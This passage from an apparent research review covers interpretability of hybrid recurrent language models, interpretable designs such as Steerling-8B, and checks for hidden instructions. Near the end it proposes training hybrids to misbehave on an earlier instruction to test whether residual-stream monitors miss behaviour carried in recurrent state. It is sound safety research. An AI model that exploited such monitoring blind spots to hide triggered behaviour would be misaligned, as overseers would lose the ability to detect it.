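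In their 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez and colleagues leave this question open. They list three questions that recurrent models raise: how the state stores and updates information, whether it holds more concepts than it has dimensions, and how to trace causal effects from one update to the next. They report that researchers have adapted several techniques to these models "with varying success". They see promise in working out which parts of interpretability depend on architecture and which reflect more general principles. Not taking a side is reasonable while there is so little evidence, but it doesn't help much in deciding how to divide a research budget.

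### Designing models that are easier to interpret

Developers could instead build models with a more readable internal structure. *The Dual-Stream Transformer* (Kerce and Fox, 2026) splits the residual stream into two parts, one updated by attention and the other by the MLPs, and restricts how attention heads exchange information. In models with 29 million parameters, keeping the heads fully independent raised the loss by 8 per cent, and a looser restriction raised it by 2.5 per cent. For a model with a loss of 3 nats per token, these increases would raise perplexity by about 27 and 8 per cent.

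In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) report a smaller penalty at a much larger scale. Their company, Guide Labs, labelled over a trillion tokens of text using a library of more than 33,000 concepts and trained the 8-billion-parameter model Steerling-8B. A module between the transformer and the final output step splits each prediction exactly into contributions from known concepts and a remainder. Users can strengthen or suppress a concept by editing its contribution.

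In tests over a thousandfold range of training compute, the module reduced performance slightly, and the reduction did not grow with scale. Steerling-8B scored within about 10 per cent of similar-sized open models trained on 2 to 16 times as much compute. That gap reflects both the module and the smaller amount of training, so the tests at different scales are better evidence of the module's effect. The developer reported all of these figures.

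The exact split also covers only the last step of the computation, so it shows which concepts contributed to a prediction but not how the layers below computed them. Labelling takes additional work that benchmark scores don't reflect. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of such designs, rates another concept-based language model, CB-LLM, as resource-intensive to train but not to run, with performance close to an ordinary model's.

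Both of these designs use transformers. The module in Steerling-8B sits above the other layers, so it could in principle be added to a recurrent model, but it would not explain what the recurrent state contains. The HiPPO-based models described earlier have states with a known meaning, but their tests used synthetic tasks. Barez and colleagues expect methods for studying already trained models to remain important in the medium term, because the systems in use still have conventional architectures.

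### What would a safety team need first?

A team checking a hybrid model for hidden instructions or an undesirable persona would first need a tested way to save, clear and restore both the attention cache and the recurrent states. The team could then find out which kind of memory carries the behaviour before studying individual layers.

Afendulev and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B a description of a persona, deleted either the attention cache or the recurrent states, and then asked a neutral question. The answers matched the persona three to five times better with only the recurrent states than with only the attention cache. As with the choice of language, a team that examined only the attention cache might find an instruction without finding what makes the model follow it.

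Cache swaps confirmed the language result. The persona result is less certain, and it relies on another language model to judge the answers.

The team would also have to reproduce how the deployed system handles its states. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) explains that the serving software determines whether a state carries over from one input to the next. If the state carries over, private information from an earlier prompt can affect how the model processes a later, public request. A test that always starts with an empty state would miss this.

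Residual-stream probes, SAEs and steering vectors are a sensible next step, because they need little adaptation and SAEs for Qwen3.5 already exist. The team could save mechanism tools for behaviours that these methods don't explain, such as one that disappears when the state is cleared but that no residual-stream probe can detect in advance.

Some hybrids also contain mixture-of-experts layers. Barez and colleagues point out that patching one value in these models can change which experts later layers select. Recording the selected experts in both the original and patched runs would show whether this has happened.

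### Evidence that would change the priorities

The most useful experiment would compare monitors on models with a known problem. Researchers could train several hybrids to misbehave in response to an instruction much earlier in the text. One monitor would read only the residual stream, and another would also read the recurrent states. If both detected the problem equally early and often, researchers would have little reason to build monitors for each type of recurrence. If the residual-stream monitor regularly missed problems that the other found, work on the recurrent states should take priority.

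Repeating the experiments by Armstrong and colleagues with transformers and hybrids would test how well general tools work across architectures. High recovery would support transferring tools between architectures. Low recovery despite good coverage would suggest that the two residual streams do not correspond in a simple linear way.

The value of architecture-specific tools also depends on how long they stay useful. In Young's tests, WriteSAE's entries beat deletion in the smallest Qwen3.5 but not in a larger version with the same recurrence. A tool that worked across model sizes would be more worth building, especially if developers settled on one kind of recurrence. The case for interpretable designs would be stronger if independent researchers confirmed, in larger models trained with equal compute, that Steerling's design reduces performance only slightly.
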